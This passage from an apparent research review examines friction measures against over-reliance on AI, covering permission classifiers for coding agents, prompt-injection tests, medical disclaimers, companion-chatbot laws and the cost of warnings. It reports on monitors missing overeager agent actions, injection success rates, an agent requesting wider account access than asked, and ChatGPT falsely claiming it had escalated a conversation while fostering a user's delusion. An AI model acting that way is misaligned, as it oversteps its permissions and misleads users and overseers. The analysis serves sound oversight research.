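| Trębacz and colleagues, Codex reviewer | 9.7% of invented overeager cases | 0.9% of requests users had approved |
| *Measuring the Permission Gate* | 81.0% of 142 | 19.8% of 111 |
| Anthropic's experiment, classifier | 11% of 1,053 | Not reported |
| Anthropic's experiment, human testers | 86% of 1,053 | Not reported |

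In the ambiguous scenarios, auto mode stopped 27 of the 142 risky actions (19.0%) and 22 of the 111 safe ones (19.8%), so it was no better than chance at telling them apart. The researchers chose hard cases, an AI judge did most of the labelling, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. The test covered how an early version handled unclear instructions, so it doesn't measure how often auto mode fails in ordinary work.

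This matches what Anthropic found when it examined the cases its classifier had missed. In most of them, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. A request to tidy up some code, for instance, isn't permission to overwrite its history. Clearly dangerous commands, like those in the experiment with 1,053 testers, are easier to judge because there is little doubt about whether the user agreed to them.

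The company's own figures are also less precise than they look. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 overeager actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. For Codex, every refusal of a request that users had approved counts as a mistake in the 0.9% figure. If users approve dangerous requests as readily as Anthropic's testers did, some of those refusals were probably right.

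False alarms do less harm here than in a chatbot's warnings, because they rarely reach the user. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. At Anthropic's measured rates, the classifier would block about 8 of them, along with about 40 safe actions, so only one block in six would be justified. A person who saw all 48 might soon start ignoring them. Instead, the agent tries another approach when an action is blocked, and turns to the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

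In the experiment, human review would have added little to the classifier, which stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught only 6 of those it missed. A careful expert would presumably catch more. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who examines every action, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

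Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged between May and June 2026. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This fits the experiment, but users had chosen their own mode and may have used the two for different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so we can't work out how often either mode led to harm without knowing what share of all sessions the system flagged in each.

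Another danger is prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in a file contains instructions meant to hijack the agent. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test this with 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. For an OpenAI model in Codex, automatic review cut the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. Without auto mode, the success rate against the Claude models was still only 0.09% on average, so most of the difference between the two products came from the models, not the reviewers. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published these results.

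### Limits that need no judgement

Unlike a fixed limit, automatic review still depends on a model inferring what the user wanted. In one incident at Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to grant a role with full control of the account. The classifier caught the mismatch. If Claude had been working from an account without permission to grant that role, the attempt would have failed even if the classifier had missed it.

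Fixed limits also allow some harmful actions and block some harmless ones. A sandbox permits any mistake that stays inside it, such as deleting an afternoon's work from the project folder, and blocks harmless actions that need the internet. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, because users have to configure each new capability. OpenAI's example of 9,280 actions shows how many approval requests a sandbox can save, but not how many of those actions were mistakes.

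People may turn off a limit that gets in their way too often. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated users switch to full access, where the sandbox no longer restrains the agent. A somewhat looser limit that people leave on can therefore be safer than a strict one they turn off.

Isolation is also less useful for a personal agent than for a coding agent. Programmers can let an agent work on a copy and inspect the result, but emails and payments have to leave the workspace to be of any use. Designers can instead cap the amount of a payment, restrict the recipients, or hold a message for a few minutes so that the user can cancel it. The delay only helps users who are paying attention.

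When a person still has to decide, a request can cover a meaningful piece of work instead of a single command. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a system in which a project's policy sets how many people must approve a finished change to each part of the code, and where Claude may approve it. If several rules apply, the strictest one counts. Reviewers see the whole change before it joins the main program. Fewer, larger decisions might hold people's attention better, as the rejection rate for plans suggests, but errors can be harder to spot in a large change. An experiment could test which effect is stronger by planting the same dangerous step in a single command, a plan and a finished change, and counting how often people catch it in each.

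## What do products and laws already require, and is it known to work?

Companies voluntarily adopted most of the measures described so far, from footers to agent approvals, and can withdraw them. Since November 2025, New York and California have made a few measures compulsory for companion chatbots, and the European Union has rules on disclosure and human oversight. Many of these rules address problems other than wrong answers, such as emotional reliance, which means depending on a chatbot for comfort or company. Emotional reliance can harm people even if everything the chatbot writes is true. It may also increase over-reliance, since people who feel close to a chatbot may be less likely to check its answers.

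### Break reminders and parental controls

In August 2025, OpenAI introduced break reminders for long ChatGPT sessions (OpenAI, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, 2025). Users see a message that they have been chatting for a while, with the question "is this a good time for a break?" (Kumar, *ChatGPT will soon remind you to take a break*, 2025). OpenAI said it would keep adjusting when and how the reminders appear (9to5Mac, *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use*, 2025).

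Session length is easy to measure but is a poor guide to risk. One person may spend four hours getting sound help with a tax return, while another may get a dangerous answer in the first minute.

It is also unclear what would count as success. In the same post, OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent than about whether people got what they came for, and that it also looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. A reminder that ends one session but doesn't affect the next morning's would look fine by that standard, though the user may depend on the chatbot as much as before. The experiments on notices and forced pauses provide only indirect evidence, because they measured people's answers to questions, not how long or how often they used a chatbot. If the findings on warning fatigue carry over, the heaviest users will be the least likely to heed the reminder because they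 will see it most often.

OpenAI also described parental controls in its 2025 post *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*. Parents can link their account to that of a teenager aged 13 or over, switch off features such as memory and chat history, and receive an alert when the system detects that the teenager is in acute distress. Rules for age-appropriate answers are on by default. These controls are adjustable safety limits set by the parent. But parents can use them only if the accounts are linked, and the families that link them may be the ones already paying attention.

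### Medical disclaimers have almost disappeared

AI models began giving fewer medical warnings during the same period that companies were adding reminders about time. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested successive generations of models on 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images (mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin). The study searched the outputs for phrases warning that the AI was no substitute for professional advice.

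| Type of model | Earliest year tested | Outputs with a disclaimer | In 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 2022 | 26.3% | 0.97% |
| Models that also read images | 2023 | 19.6% | 1.05% |

In the first row, disclaimers fell from about 132 to about 5 per 500 answers. By 2025, most of the models gave none.

The count covers only text the models wrote, so it leaves out any fixed notice a company displays below the chat box. It also can't show that patients are worse off. These disclaimers resemble general notices, which have had weak effects in trials. Losing them matters more if the 2022 models tended to add them to riskier answers, where they would have worked as rough just-in-time warnings. Even poorly targeted expressions of doubt can help when many answers are wrong, as randomly placed hedges did in Kim's medical experiment.

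The study doesn't establish why the disclaimers disappeared. One plausible cause is training on human ratings, which tends to penalise expressions of doubt. Sharma and colleagues want disclaimers back, adapted to the clinical context of each answer. That is sensible, but developers would need to know which answers are risky, and the detectors tested so far are not very good at identifying them.

### Who must be told that a chatbot isn't human

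American states have concentrated on a different reminder. California's first law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025), defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts customer service bots and some others. A chatbot doesn't have to be sold as a companion to qualify, so the law probably covers some general-purpose chatbots too, according to Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's second statute on the subject, also called Adam's Law, in September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT.

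New York's rule is one sentence in the New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025). Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets a similar duty that covers far more than AI companions.

| Rule | Applies | Who must be told | What | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Section 1702 | Since 5 November 2025 | Every user of an AI companion | They are not communicating with a human | At the start, though once a day is enough, and at least every three hours of continuous use |
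| California, SB 243 | Since 1 January 2026 | Users, if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human | It is artificial and not human | No interval set |
| California, SB 243 | 1 January to 31 December 2026 | Users the company knows are under 18 | It is artificial and not human, and they should take a break | At least every three hours of continuous use |
| California, Adam's Law | From 1 July 2027 | Users under 18 | They are dealing with an AI | Periodically during long interactions |
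| EU AI Act, Article 50 | In force | People dealing directly with an AI, unless it is obvious | They are dealing with an AI | By the first interaction at the latest |

California appears to require no break reminders for children between 1 January and 1 July 2027. Adam's Law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), takes effect on 1 January and deletes the three-hour reminder without giving that deletion a later start date. The duties that replace the reminder begin only on 1 July. Companies may well keep their reminders running, since removing them for six months would not be worth the effort.

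Only the attorney general can enforce New York's law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. By contrast, SB 243 lets anyone injured by a violation sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

### A reminder for people who already know

Most people who use a companion app know that it is software, as New York lawmaker Alex Bores accepts. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, he argues that people who know they are talking to an AI still start treating it as a person with emotions, and that a reminder interrupts this process before an attachment forms.

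If he is right, the notice works by interrupting people rather than informing them, which makes it a form of friction. Its effect should depend on timing and on whether people still pay attention to it. Someone who chats for an hour every evening will see New York's notice once a day, perhaps in the same words and the same place each time. In the app-store experiment by Vance's team, warnings that kept changing their appearance lost less of their effect than identical ones. New York's rule doesn't require variation, but its wording allows it, so a company could comply with a varied notice, which may work better.

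The reminder might also do harm. A lonely person may talk to a chatbot because nobody else is available, and a message that no human is there could remind them of this without offering any other company. Someone in distress might stop confiding in the chatbot and tell nobody instead. Because the law imposes the notice on every user, it is important to know how often either happens. A fair test would have to measure loneliness and contact with other people as well as time spent in the app, because a fall in use could mean that people had gone back to their friends or that they had lost a source of comfort.

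### When a long chat builds a false belief

Emotional reliance and over-reliance can occur together in very long conversations. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). Over nearly a month, ChatGPT had persuaded Brooks that the fate of the world depended on him. It convinced him, among other things, that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet, and urged him to contact government agencies about them.

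A three-hour rule might have had little effect in this case. A million words over 30 days is about 33,000 words a day, which takes a little over two hours to read at 240 words a minute. Brooks's own typing would have added to that, but any real pause might have restarted the three-hour count. A notice would certainly have appeared at the start of each day, but Brooks already knew he was using an OpenAI product, and his mistake was to believe what it wrote.

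Asking the chatbot didn't help either. When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation for review, and when he questioned this, it insisted that it had flagged the conversation manually. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do this. Brooks then wrote to the company's support team, which first explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. Its next reply was a generic message about hallucination and the need to approach ChatGPT critically, which Brooks had already learned from experience.

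Adler also found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in these transcripts. In principle, these flags could have served as a warning sign far more relevant than session length. They could trigger a new conversation without the earlier history, a specific warning or a review by a person. Adler recommends giving chatbots an accurate list of their own features, testing whether they describe themselves honestly, and staffing support teams to handle such reports. His advice is reasonable, but it comes from close study of one episode, which doesn't show how often the tools would flag harmless conversations, such as one in which a novelist works out a plot about saving the world.

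Measures against such spirals are harder to test than a warning on a quiz question. Researchers can't ethically talk people into delusions, so they would have to use simulated users or harmless false beliefs. They could then check whether a model is more likely to endorse the belief after 200 messages than after 10, and whether a given measure changes that. Even a good result would not show how a real person in Brooks's state would react to being contradicted.

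### Time limits and forbidden behaviour for children

Adam's Law requires much more than reminders. From July 2027, a company that lets children use a companion chatbot must by default end any session after one hour and stop a child's use after two hours a day. Push notifications and the chatbot's use of past conversations in new ones must also be off by default, with some exceptions for those aged 16 and 17. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings, so the strict limits apply even if a family never opens the parental controls.

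The law also requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to a child that it is conscious or capable of emotion, expressing romantic interest, using flattery out of proportion to the context, discouraging breaks, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. These safety limits on what the system may say address the causes of attachment more directly than a notice does. A chatbot that tells a child it misses her contradicts its own hourly reminders that it is a machine.

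New York will apply a similar ban from 1 January 2027. Its law lists a dozen unsafe features, including flattery, encouraging secrecy and any suggestion that the chatbot has emotions or a real relationship with the child. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, said that several categories are broadly worded or undefined, and questioned "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Developers will face this problem when they build a filter, because telling a child that her essay is good may be accurate feedback or flattery, depending on the essay.

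None of this protects a child whom the system mistakes for an adult. The reminder in SB 243 applies only if the company knows that a user is a minor, which gives companies little reason to find out. Under Adam's Law, they must either determine every user's age or give everyone the children's protections. Apps will mostly get the age from the phone's operating system, which asks for it when someone sets up an account. Browsers don't provide that signal, so Eichen and Leong expect companies to use methods such as facial analysis or identity documents there, because the proposed regulations don't accept a user's own statement of age. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that New York will require companies to offer several methods, including at least one that needs no government identification, and to delete the age data afterwards.

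A time limit will cap how long a child spends with a chatbot, provided the age check works and the child doesn't switch to another service. California's two-hour limit covers all the companion chatbots one company controls, but a child can still spend two hours with each of several companies' chatbots. Spending less time with a chatbot may or may not make children safer or less attached, possibly depending on what they do instead.

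Adam's Law may eventually produce some of the missing evidence. Companies must test every two years whether children and parents can find and use the safety features. These tests will show whether the controls are usable, which is necessary, but they won't measure harm. Independent auditors must also describe how companies tested whether their protections work. The first audits are due by January 2029, and companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The public will see only a high-level summary, so outside researchers may learn that a company tested a measure but not how well it performed.

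### Crisis messages

SB 243 also requires companion chatbots operating in California to have a procedure for handling suicidal users, which must include referring anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. This referral is a just-in-time warning, triggered by what the user says. Unlike many warnings about wrong answers, it also gives the user something useful to do next.

For children, Adam's Law adds a second step if the company finds a credible and imminent threat. The company must either notify a parent whose account is linked, unless this could put the child in serious danger, or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes a stricter rule, reporting that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Once a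 company knows that a child has seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations, it must tell a parent where practicable.

It makes sense to set a higher threshold for alerting parents than for showing a helpline number, because a false alarm to parents does more harm. If 20 of 10,000 teenage users are in immediate danger, and a detector catches 16 of them but also flags 1% of the rest, only about one in seven alerts is justified. Showing a helpline number to 100 teenagers who don't need it does little damage, but sending 100 mistaken alerts to parents could teach those teenagers to hide what they are feeling, and some would move to a chatbot that doesn't report them.

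From July 2027, companies must tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many referrals their chatbots made and describe their procedures. The office will publish the data. But a count of referrals doesn't measure how many people in danger the system missed, how many referrals were unnecessary, or whether anyone called. A company that lowers its threshold for making referrals will report more of them without necessarily helping more people.

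### Making overseers aware of automation bias

Of these rules, only the EU's AI Act deals with over-reliance by name. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, such as those that help select job applicants or assess loan applications. Providers must supply these systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

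These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. An ordinary chatbot that answers questions about travel or homework usually won't be subject to these duties and only has to meet Article 50.

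Awareness alone is unlikely to be enough. The trained physicians in the Pakistani trial still did worse with flawed advice than with sound advice. The trial had no untrained doctors to compare them with, so the course may have kept them from doing even worse. Telling people to distrust an AI also did not reliably help.

The other parts of Article 14 have more promise, if companies take them seriously. Providers could help overseers understand a system's limits, as the article requires, by giving them notes on the kinds of case where it often fails, like those that helped people correct the classifier in Cabrera's experiment. They could also try to comply by just adding a paragraph about automation bias to the manual. The two approaches would probably have very different effects, and the article's wording leaves room for dispute about which is sufficient. The power to override a system is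 also of little use to a recruiter who has to get through 300 applications by evening and has no time to check the reasons for the scores.

### A disclaimer doesn't settle who is responsible

A company might add a notice for legal protection even if it expects no one to read it. Blanchard and colleagues think this protection is limited. Their main example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case in which the airline's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about discounted bereavement fares. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible, even though the correct rule was elsewhere on its website.

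The passenger didn't have to check one part of the airline's website against another, whereas the usual notice tells users to check important information themselves. But the decision came from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. It also depended on whether the airline was responsible for its chatbot, not on the wording of a warning, so a prominent disclaimer might matter more in another case.

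Courts have been less sympathetic to lawyers. In several countries they have punished lawyers for filing documents with citations that an AI had invented, treating the false citations as a failure to check rather than an excusable fault in the tool. This difference is reasonable because a lawyer has a professional duty to read the cases she cites and the means to look them up, while an airline's customer has good reason to assume that the airline knows its own rules. On this view, whoever was in the best position to prevent the mistake is responsible, and a warning in small print does little to change that.

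California's SB 243 and Adam's Law both state that their duties apply in addition to any others, so a company that shows every required reminder can still be liable under other laws. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults in breach of consumer protection law. The courts hearing those claims may have to decide how much weight to give a warning when the company that displays it also controls the chatbot's subsequent replies.

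## What do these measures cost in usefulness?

Warnings, pauses and refusals can make an AI less useful by leading users to reject correct answers, spend longer on every answer, or give up on a tool that would have helped them. Bo and colleagues measured several of these effects in an experiment with 400 people.

### Three measures against no measure

Each participant answered two hard reasoning questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the contents of two jars, one holding 403 chickpeas and the other 856 jellybeans. They answered once before and once after seeing advice prepared with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers showed good and bad advice equally often. Correct answers earned a small bonus.

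About 100 people saw the advice unchanged. Another 100 saw it with a disclaimer at the end that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". A third group saw it with low-probability words highlighted, in pink below about 61% and in red below about 37%. The last group saw an implied answer, meaning an argument or calculation without its conclusion, which they had to work out themselves.

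These are the results for the reasoning questions, including the appropriate reliance ratio (1 is no better than chance).

| | No measure | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Implied answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice accepted | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Bad advice rejected | 44% | 56% | 62% | 63% |
| Ratio | 1.17 | 1.62 | 1.35 | 1.54 |

Highlighting and the implied answer significantly increased the rejection of bad advice. They also seem to have made people reject more good advice, although the drops in acceptance, of 14 and 8 points, could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio (p = 0.04).

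That is a surprisingly good result for a fixed sentence, but it may be luck. Bo's team made 12 comparisons between this ratio and the control group's, because they tested three measures on the reasoning task and scored the counting task at three levels of strictness. One result at p = 0.04 among 12 is weak evidence. The reasoning task also had only two questions, and the researchers asked participants not to look anything up, so a reminder to "verify" could only make them reconsider their answers.

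On the counting task, no measure significantly improved the ratio, and the losses were clearer. Advice counted as good if following it would bring the person closer to the true number. When any real movement towards the advice counted as accepting it, people who had to finish the calculation themselves accepted 67% of the good advice, compared with 91% in the control group. They also rejected 43% of the bad advice, compared with 15%. Highlighting reduced the share of good advice that people adopted almost completely, from 47% to 30%.

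Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups on either task. Better reliance decisions don't necessarily produce more right answers, because someone who rejects bad advice may keep their own wrong answer. Across all groups, participants answered 36.0% of the reasoning questions correctly before seeing the advice and 46.1% after. They would have reached 62.1% if they had chosen the right answer every time either they or the AI had it. On the jars, the average error was 45.7% before the advice and 47.0% after.

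The measures also differed in how much time they took. The disclaimer added little. Highlighting significantly increased the time people spent on the advice relative to the original question, and the implied answer nearly doubled it on the counting task. People in all three groups found the advice less helpful than the control group did. Those who saw highlighting also rated the advice less accurate and said it gave them less confidence.

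Confidence mostly didn't drop when people made wrong decisions, which is when a drop would be welcome. On the reasoning questions, people's confidence rose more after they had wrongly accepted or rejected advice than after they had judged it correctly. When each group was analysed separately, this pattern was statistically significant only for highlighting. The disclaimer also did better here, because people who followed the advice gained less confidence when it was bad. Misplaced confidence may do harm outside an experiment, since someone who feels surer of a wrong answer has less reason to check it later.

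### When a measure pays for itself

Whether a measure is worthwhile depends on how many good answers it makes people reject for each mistake it prevents. Both numbers follow from how often the AI is right and how far the measure lowers people's acceptance of its answers:

good answers lost = share of good answers × fall in their acceptance

mistakes prevented = share of bad answers × fall in their acceptance

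Multiplying each by its cost and comparing the two gives a break-even rule. A measure pays if:

cost of accepting a bad answer ÷ cost of rejecting a good one > (share of good answers × fall in their acceptance) ÷ (share of bad answers × fall in theirs)

The blunt warning in the invented example at the start lowers acceptance of good advice by 0.20 and of bad advice by 0.15. If half the answers are good, the warning is worthwhile only if accepting a bad answer does at least 1.3 times as much harm as rejecting a good one, as before. If 95% are good, then out of 1,000 answers the warning makes people reject 190 good ones and prevents 7.5 mistakes, so accepting a bad answer must do about 25 times as much harm.

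The table gives the cost ratio each measure needs. The last two columns use the rates that Bo's team found on the reasoning questions.

| Share of answers that are good | Blunt warning | Highlighting | Implied answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 80% | 5.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| 95% | 25 | 15 | 8 |
| 99% | 132 | 77 | 42 |

The disclaimer has no column because acceptance of good advice rose slightly in that group, so the measured result would make it worthwhile at any ratio. If that rise was due to chance and the disclaimer actually reduces acceptance slightly, it would need a minimum ratio to be worthwhile, as the other measures do. All these figures also assume that people would react to a measure the same way when the AI is right 95% of the time as when it is right half the time, which nobody has shown.

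A warning is easier to justify if it appears only on risky answers. In the invented example described earlier, 5% of all answers were wrong, but about 30% of those the detector flagged were. Showing the same blunt warning only on flagged answers lowers the ratio needed to justify it from 25 to about 3. A warning that isn't worth showing on every answer can therefore be worth showing on flagged ones, even if the detector is imperfect.

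The rule leaves out the extra time people spend on every answer, good or bad. Suppose a measure adds 20 seconds to each of 1,000 answers and prevents 7.5 mistakes. That is 5.6 hours of extra reading, or about 44 minutes per mistake prevented, not counting any good answers lost. That much time may be worthwhile for a surgeon but unreasonable for someone planning a picnic.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), extra information made people follow an AI's advice more often without making them better at telling when to follow it. The AI was right 75% of the time. The plainest version showed only its overall advice, while the fullest also showed separate advice for each type of input and a written explanation. People accepted 77.4% of the correct advice with the fullest version and 67.8% with the plainest, but they overrode 35.4% of the incorrect advice with the fullest version and 43.8% with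 the plainest.

The plain version led people to accept fewer wrong answers, so a designer could treat it as a safety measure. By the break-even rule, however, it is better only if accepting a wrong answer does more than 3.4 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. If the two errors are equally harmful, the fuller version is better, with 66.9% right decisions against 61.8% for the plain version.

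*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates two problems that these figures combine: losses from following an AI too often or too seldom overall, and losses from failing to distinguish when to follow it. A blunt measure changes only how often people follow the AI. If 95% of answers are good, someone who can't tell good answers from bad ones should accept them all unless accepting a bad one does more than 19 times as much harm as rejecting a good one.

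Some measures avoid the trade-off by helping people tell when the AI is right and when it is wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested different ways for an AI assistant to help people check facts, on cases where the AI itself was fairly unsure. When the assistant showed evidence but not its own verdict, people were right 79.3% of the time on the cases the AI had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% without its help. On the cases it had misjudged, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% without help, which was not a significant difference. Other forms of help that raised accuracy most when the AI was right also lowered it most when the AI was wrong. A measure like the evidence display can be justified without weighing gains in some cases against losses in others, although people still have to spend time reading the evidence.

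### Better models make blunt warnings more expensive

The share of good answers has risen quickly. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows that 20.6% of answers in real use from GPT-4o, the model in Bo's experiment, contained at least one major false claim, compared with 4.8% from GPT-5-thinking, a 2025 model. If we count every such answer as bad, the blunt warning needed a cost ratio of about 5 to be worthwhile with the older model and 26 with the newer one. The same warning could therefore have been defensible in 2024 and harmful a year later.

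Companies might respond by removing their warnings as models improve. One objection is that people get worse at spotting errors as errors become rarer. This effect is best known from visual searches. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of rounds of a phone game in which players look for forbidden objects in luggage, and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest ones. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people labelling images also missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. In one version of the task, where 10% of the images contained targets, they missed more than half of the targets.

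The effect may be weaker when people read a chatbot's answer than when they search a suitcase, because the tasks differ. But research on automation suggests a similar problem. According to *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating AI in clinical decisions, automation bias is strongest under time pressure and when the system has been very accurate before.

This is a reason to address rare errors, but it doesn't justify the blunt warning. If people rarely notice the errors, a warning will prevent fewer of them. Suppose it still lowers acceptance of good answers by 20 percentage points but now lowers acceptance of bad ones by only 5. If 95% of answers are good, accepting a bad answer would have to be 76 times as harmful as rejecting a good one for the warning to be worthwhile, up from 25 times.

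The remaining errors may also be on simple tasks, which a user who has watched a model solve hard problems has little reason to check. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. When a model had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and close variants of a question, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

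As models get stronger, people also ask them different things. Someone who used an early chatbot for party games may ask a later one about drug doses or a legal deadline, so the average mistake may do more harm even as mistakes become rarer. The cost ratio could then rise along with the share of good answers. It won't rise equally for every question, though, and a measure applied to every answer also makes the chatbot less useful for party games.

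### Good advice that people don't take

Under-reliance is a harmful side effect for people who needed the answer they rejected. A patient who ignores correct advice to go to hospital may be as badly off as one who follows wrong advice to stay at home. Most research on these measures set out to reduce over-reliance, which can make this harm easy to overlook.

In some settings, under-reliance is the more common error. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with AI help. They missed 3.9% of the opportunities to take good help, and the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right at first. Under-reliance rose to 64.5% when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, because teams treated the agreement as confirmation. The strongest teams weren't necessarily the best at using AI, as one strong team under-relied on it and one weak team over-relied.

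Explaining an accurate AI's answers doesn't always make people more willing to accept them. Yazan and colleagues cite work by Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues in which some people hesitated to accept predictions from a model much more accurate than humans, even when the predictions came with explanations.

In a study by Bean and colleagues, members of the public used language models to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios and what kind of care to seek. According to Blanchard and colleagues' summary of the results, these people did worse on both tasks than the models did alone, and no better than people who used their usual resources.

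This result shows that a model's own test score is a poor guide to how much users benefit from it. It doesn't prove under-reliance. Users may have rejected right answers, but they may also have described the symptoms badly or misunderstood the model's answers. A warning that makes users more hesitant could widen the gap between the model's score and their own results if they are already ignoring good suggestions, and it wouldn't help them describe symptoms better.

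Doctors can also miss out on the benefit of a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to a model and 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the group with conventional resources.

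*A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* used chat logs from two trials to test whether the physicians had told the model too little. Some physicians pasted in the whole case, some pasted parts of it, some wrote a summary and others typed short queries as if using a search engine. None of these approaches was associated with higher scores. Other explanations remain, including how the physicians interpreted the answers and whether they took them seriously, but the study didn't test those directly.

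### Impatience

Friction makes even people who trust the tool wait. In *To Use or Not to Use*, Qiao, Vermeulen and colleagues (2025) studied how well people judge whether a wait is worthwhile. They had 508 people colour a picture of 225 squares by number, once by hand and once with a tool that coloured the squares after a delay. Because the tool was simulated, the researchers could set the delay anywhere from 0 to 210 seconds and the error rate from 0% to 75%. Participants knew both figures and had to correct every wrong square.

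The researchers then asked how long a wait and how high an error rate people would accept for another picture, reminding them that the aim was to finish quickly. They compared each reply with the break-even point for that person:

longest worthwhile wait = time by hand − time to correct the tool's mistakes

One participant took 180 seconds to do the task by hand and 50 seconds to correct the tool's mistakes. The tool would therefore have saved time with any wait under 130 seconds, but the participant was willing to wait only 45 seconds.

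People judged well whether to use the tool when its speed and accuracy were both very good or both very bad. They tended to refuse it when both were moderate, which Qiao's team calls the gulf of impatience. They overused it when it was fast but made many mistakes, or accurate but very slow. Over-reliance has an unusual meaning here, since participants corrected all the errors and lost only time.

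Two thirds of the participants said they had estimated how long each method would take. Others relied on gut feeling or chose the method they found more fun. Their strategy made little difference to how well they chose.

This matters for designers who use delays to make people think. A 30-second pause, like the one in Buçinca's experiment, can turn a fast tool into a moderately slow one, which some people will refuse even though it would still save them time. Telling them the error rate may not help, since these participants already knew it. Qiao and colleagues suggest letting the AI work in the background while the user does something else. Users then lose no time waiting for an ordinary task, but this wouldn't suit a pause meant to make them think about the answer.

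### Should medicine and law accept some under-reliance?

The argument for caution is that wrongly trusting an AI often does far more harm than wrongly doubting it. A lawyer who doubts a genuine citation spends a few minutes looking it up, while one who trusts an invented citation may face a judge's sanctions and damage a client's case. The second mistake can easily be 25 times as harmful as the first, so lawyers should probably doubt every citation an AI gives them, even from a model that is nearly always right.

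In medicine, people do accept harmful advice from a source with a good record. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes a study of an AI adviser in 16 Kenyan primary care clinics. Its guidance matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, but it made harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters, most often unsuitable medication. Clinicians followed at least part of the harmful advice in 59% of those encounters, or about 46 of every 1,000 encounters overall.

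Follow-up found that no patient was harmed as a result. This could mean that the errors were less serious than they looked, something else in the clinic caught them, or the patients were lucky. If 7.8% of the advice is bad, the blunt warning needs a cost ratio of about 16 to be worthwhile. One death would easily justify that ratio, but a series of harmless errors would not.

How much people rely on AI also varies by profession. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists mostly relied on their own judgement rather than AI. The same warning might help the nurses and make the dermatologists' decisions worse. *Human-AI Collaboration in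 Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found cases where clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw an AI make mistakes, even though it was performing within the expected range.

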